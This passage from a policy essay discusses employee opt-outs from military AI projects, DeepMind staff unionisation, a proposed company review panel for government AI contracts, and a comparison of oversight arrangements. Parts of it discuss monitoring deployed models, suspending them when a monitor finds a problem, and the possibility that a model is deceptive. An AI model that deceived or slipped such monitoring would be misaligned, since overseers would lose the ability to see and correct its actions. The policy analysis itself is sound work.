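Such a right would presumably work much like an ordinary transfer. If an employee objected to a project she was assigned, the company would give her other work without penalising her. Some employees surely transfer this way already, as the survey by Aiken and colleagues suggests. A formal right would mainly help employees with unsympathetic managers.

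An opt-out addresses the same problem as claim 1, but only for the company. It keeps objectors from resigning but makes it easier for them to avoid the military project. Suppose a company employs 10 alignment researchers, 5 of whom object to a project. Without an opt-out, 2 of the 5 resign and the other 3 reluctantly agree to work on it, so the project can draw on 8 people. With an opt-out, all 10 stay, but the project can draw on only 5, which is 3 fewer than without it.

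The military may still gain something from the 2 who stay, if it uses the same model as civilian customers. Because their work could still reach the military this way, an opt-out may not satisfy some objectors. Liguori, for example, could have declined every military assignment without changing what the company sold.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation body, as Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported. The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind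 Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 employees would be eligible, and staff expect a vote in the coming months.

The staff might win the ballot and still not get the opt-out. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), management's legal position is that the union could bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which projects people work on. This position seems sound, because British law requires an employer to bargain with a union recognised in this way only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to more. The staff would then have to persuade Google to go further than the law requires.

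They do have some bargaining power. Steinhorn, whose newsletter comes from an agency that campaigns for workers, reports that the company worries a good deal about losing staff who are hard to replace. The unions also plan "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on products such as Gemini. If alignment researchers joined, the strikes would also interrupt safety work.

An opt-out is also less useful if the people who take it cannot explain why. A researcher who declines a project because she thinks its model is unsafe may know something that the people working on it need to know, so a good opt-out would let her tell them. When Liguori resigned, she published DeepMind's employment agreement, which barred staff for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that after the publicity the company was looking to change the clause, including for people who had already signed.

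### Turner's review panel

Turner's proposal for Google includes a narrower right to stop work. He later published a version that any AI company could use, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Under its two standards, a person must exercise real control over each decision to use force, and the company's AI must not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody had a specific reason to investigate. A seven-member panel checks contracts against these standards.

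The company's chief scientist appoints the panel. At least four members come from AI research, two from teams that work on defence or government contracts, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The two from the defence side step aside when the panel reviews their own team's contract. Only two or three members have top-secret clearances. They read the secret details and give the others an unclassified summary, so most seats can go to people who would not or could not get a clearance. Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews and have four or more full-time staff.

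A contract that might involve targeting or profiling goes to the panel before anyone signs it:

1. Once the panel has the complete documents, it has ten working days to reach a finding, and it can take up to ten more.
2. If it finds that the contract breaks a standard, it tells the chief scientist within two working days.
3. The chief scientist has two working days to approve the contract anyway or pass the decision to the chief executive. Either of them can overrule the panel, but must explain why in writing.
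4. If a majority of the panel still disagrees, the company counts the decision as an override in a yearly report to all its AI staff.

The members can also take a disagreement to a committee of the company's board if six of the seven support doing so, or five if the disagreement concerns the use of force. The board does not have to act. Turner included this step partly so he could give it up in negotiations.

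Most contracts would not have to wait for a review. Logistics, translation and cyber contracts could start at once and be reviewed within 15 working days. The slowest review would take 24 working days, or nearly five weeks, to reach the chief executive. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to answer his ultimatum. A company facing a deadline that short would have to either refuse to sign until the review was over or break its own rules.

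The panel could not block a contract. Turner relied on disclosure instead. He wrote the rules to stop managers from quietly weakening the panel, as he thinks they did with Google's 2018 principles. To dissolve the panel or cut its budget, the company would have to give AI staff 30 days' notice and reveal any unresolved findings. A member who resigned over how the company handled a finding would tell staff the general reason.

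An employee could also ask whether her project met the standards. If leaders had overruled the panel's objection, the company could not require her to continue working on it. This right would cause less sorting than the one the DeepMind staff want, because it would apply only after the panel had objected, so some objectors would stay on projects the panel approved.

The yearly report would discourage executives from further overrides only if they expected staff to react to it. Turner's panel therefore still depends on some employees being willing to protest or leave, although he wanted a system that relied less on such employees.

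The panel's one firm power would be to stop the company from removing or weakening its monitoring of sensitive military uses. Any use that involved targeting or profiling would have to run where the company could monitor it and suspend it within 72 hours. Isolated networks could have only narrow models, for tasks such as translation, with their other abilities removed as far as possible. These rules are the part of the framework most relevant to claim 4, because they would let the company's safety staff keep seeing what the model was doing. The two standards concern how people use the model, so a contract could meet both even if the model was deceptive.

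Turner also gave companies a selfish reason to adopt the framework. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor that had worked at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Turner thought careful records of its reviews could help an AI company defend itself in a similar lawsuit, though no court has held an AI supplier liable in this way. But his framework would make the panel's discussions legally privileged, so a court or the public might see the records only if the company chose to release them.

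No company is known to have adopted the framework. Google signed its deal while Turner's proposal was still awaiting evaluation, and he had expected the Pentagon not to want any terms. A company review can still affect what the company does when managers support it, as with the $100 million drone contest that Google left in February 2026. But The Next Web reported that the classified contract Google signed two months later lets the government ask for changes to the model's safety settings.

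### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Access to military use | Authority | Independence | Acceptability to objectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's cleared researchers | Potentially close and continuous, but details are secret | Not public | Low, since their employer sells the model | Low, except for people who mainly fear unmonitored AI |
| JASON | Secret briefings on questions a sponsor chooses | Advice only | High from companies, lower from the Pentagon | Fairly high |
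| Federally funded centres | Often close | Advice only | High from companies, low from the Pentagon | Low |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Mostly models outside classified networks | Advice only | Fairly high from both | High |
| Detachment 201 | Tasks that Army lawyers approve | Advice only | Low | Very low |
| Opt-outs | None for those who use them | Over one's own work | Depends on protection from managers | Very high |
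| Turner's panel (not adopted) | Contracts, plus secret details for two or three members | Advice, plus a veto over removing monitoring | Moderate, since members are employees | Fairly high, except for people who reject all military work |

The acceptability ratings are judgements, because nobody seems to have asked objectors which of these arrangements they would join. Surveying them would be fairly cheap and might show that people who refuse a job at the Pentagon would happily test models at CAISI.

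The arrangements that objectors are most likely to accept give them the least knowledge of what the military is doing. This may matter less than it seems, because alignment researchers can build a monitor at a civilian institute and people with security clearances can run it. Those people would need enough training to recognise a serious warning, but not the expertise to invent the monitor.

Somebody would also need the power to suspend the model when the monitor found a problem. No existing arrangement is publicly known to give a safety specialist that power. Turner's framework would have let a company suspend its model, and Emil Michael would probably have objected that companies should not decide how the military uses AI. Giving the power to a government tester instead would avoid that objection. Even DOT&E has less power than that over major weapons. It has to report on their tests before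 full production, but other officials decide whether to go ahead.
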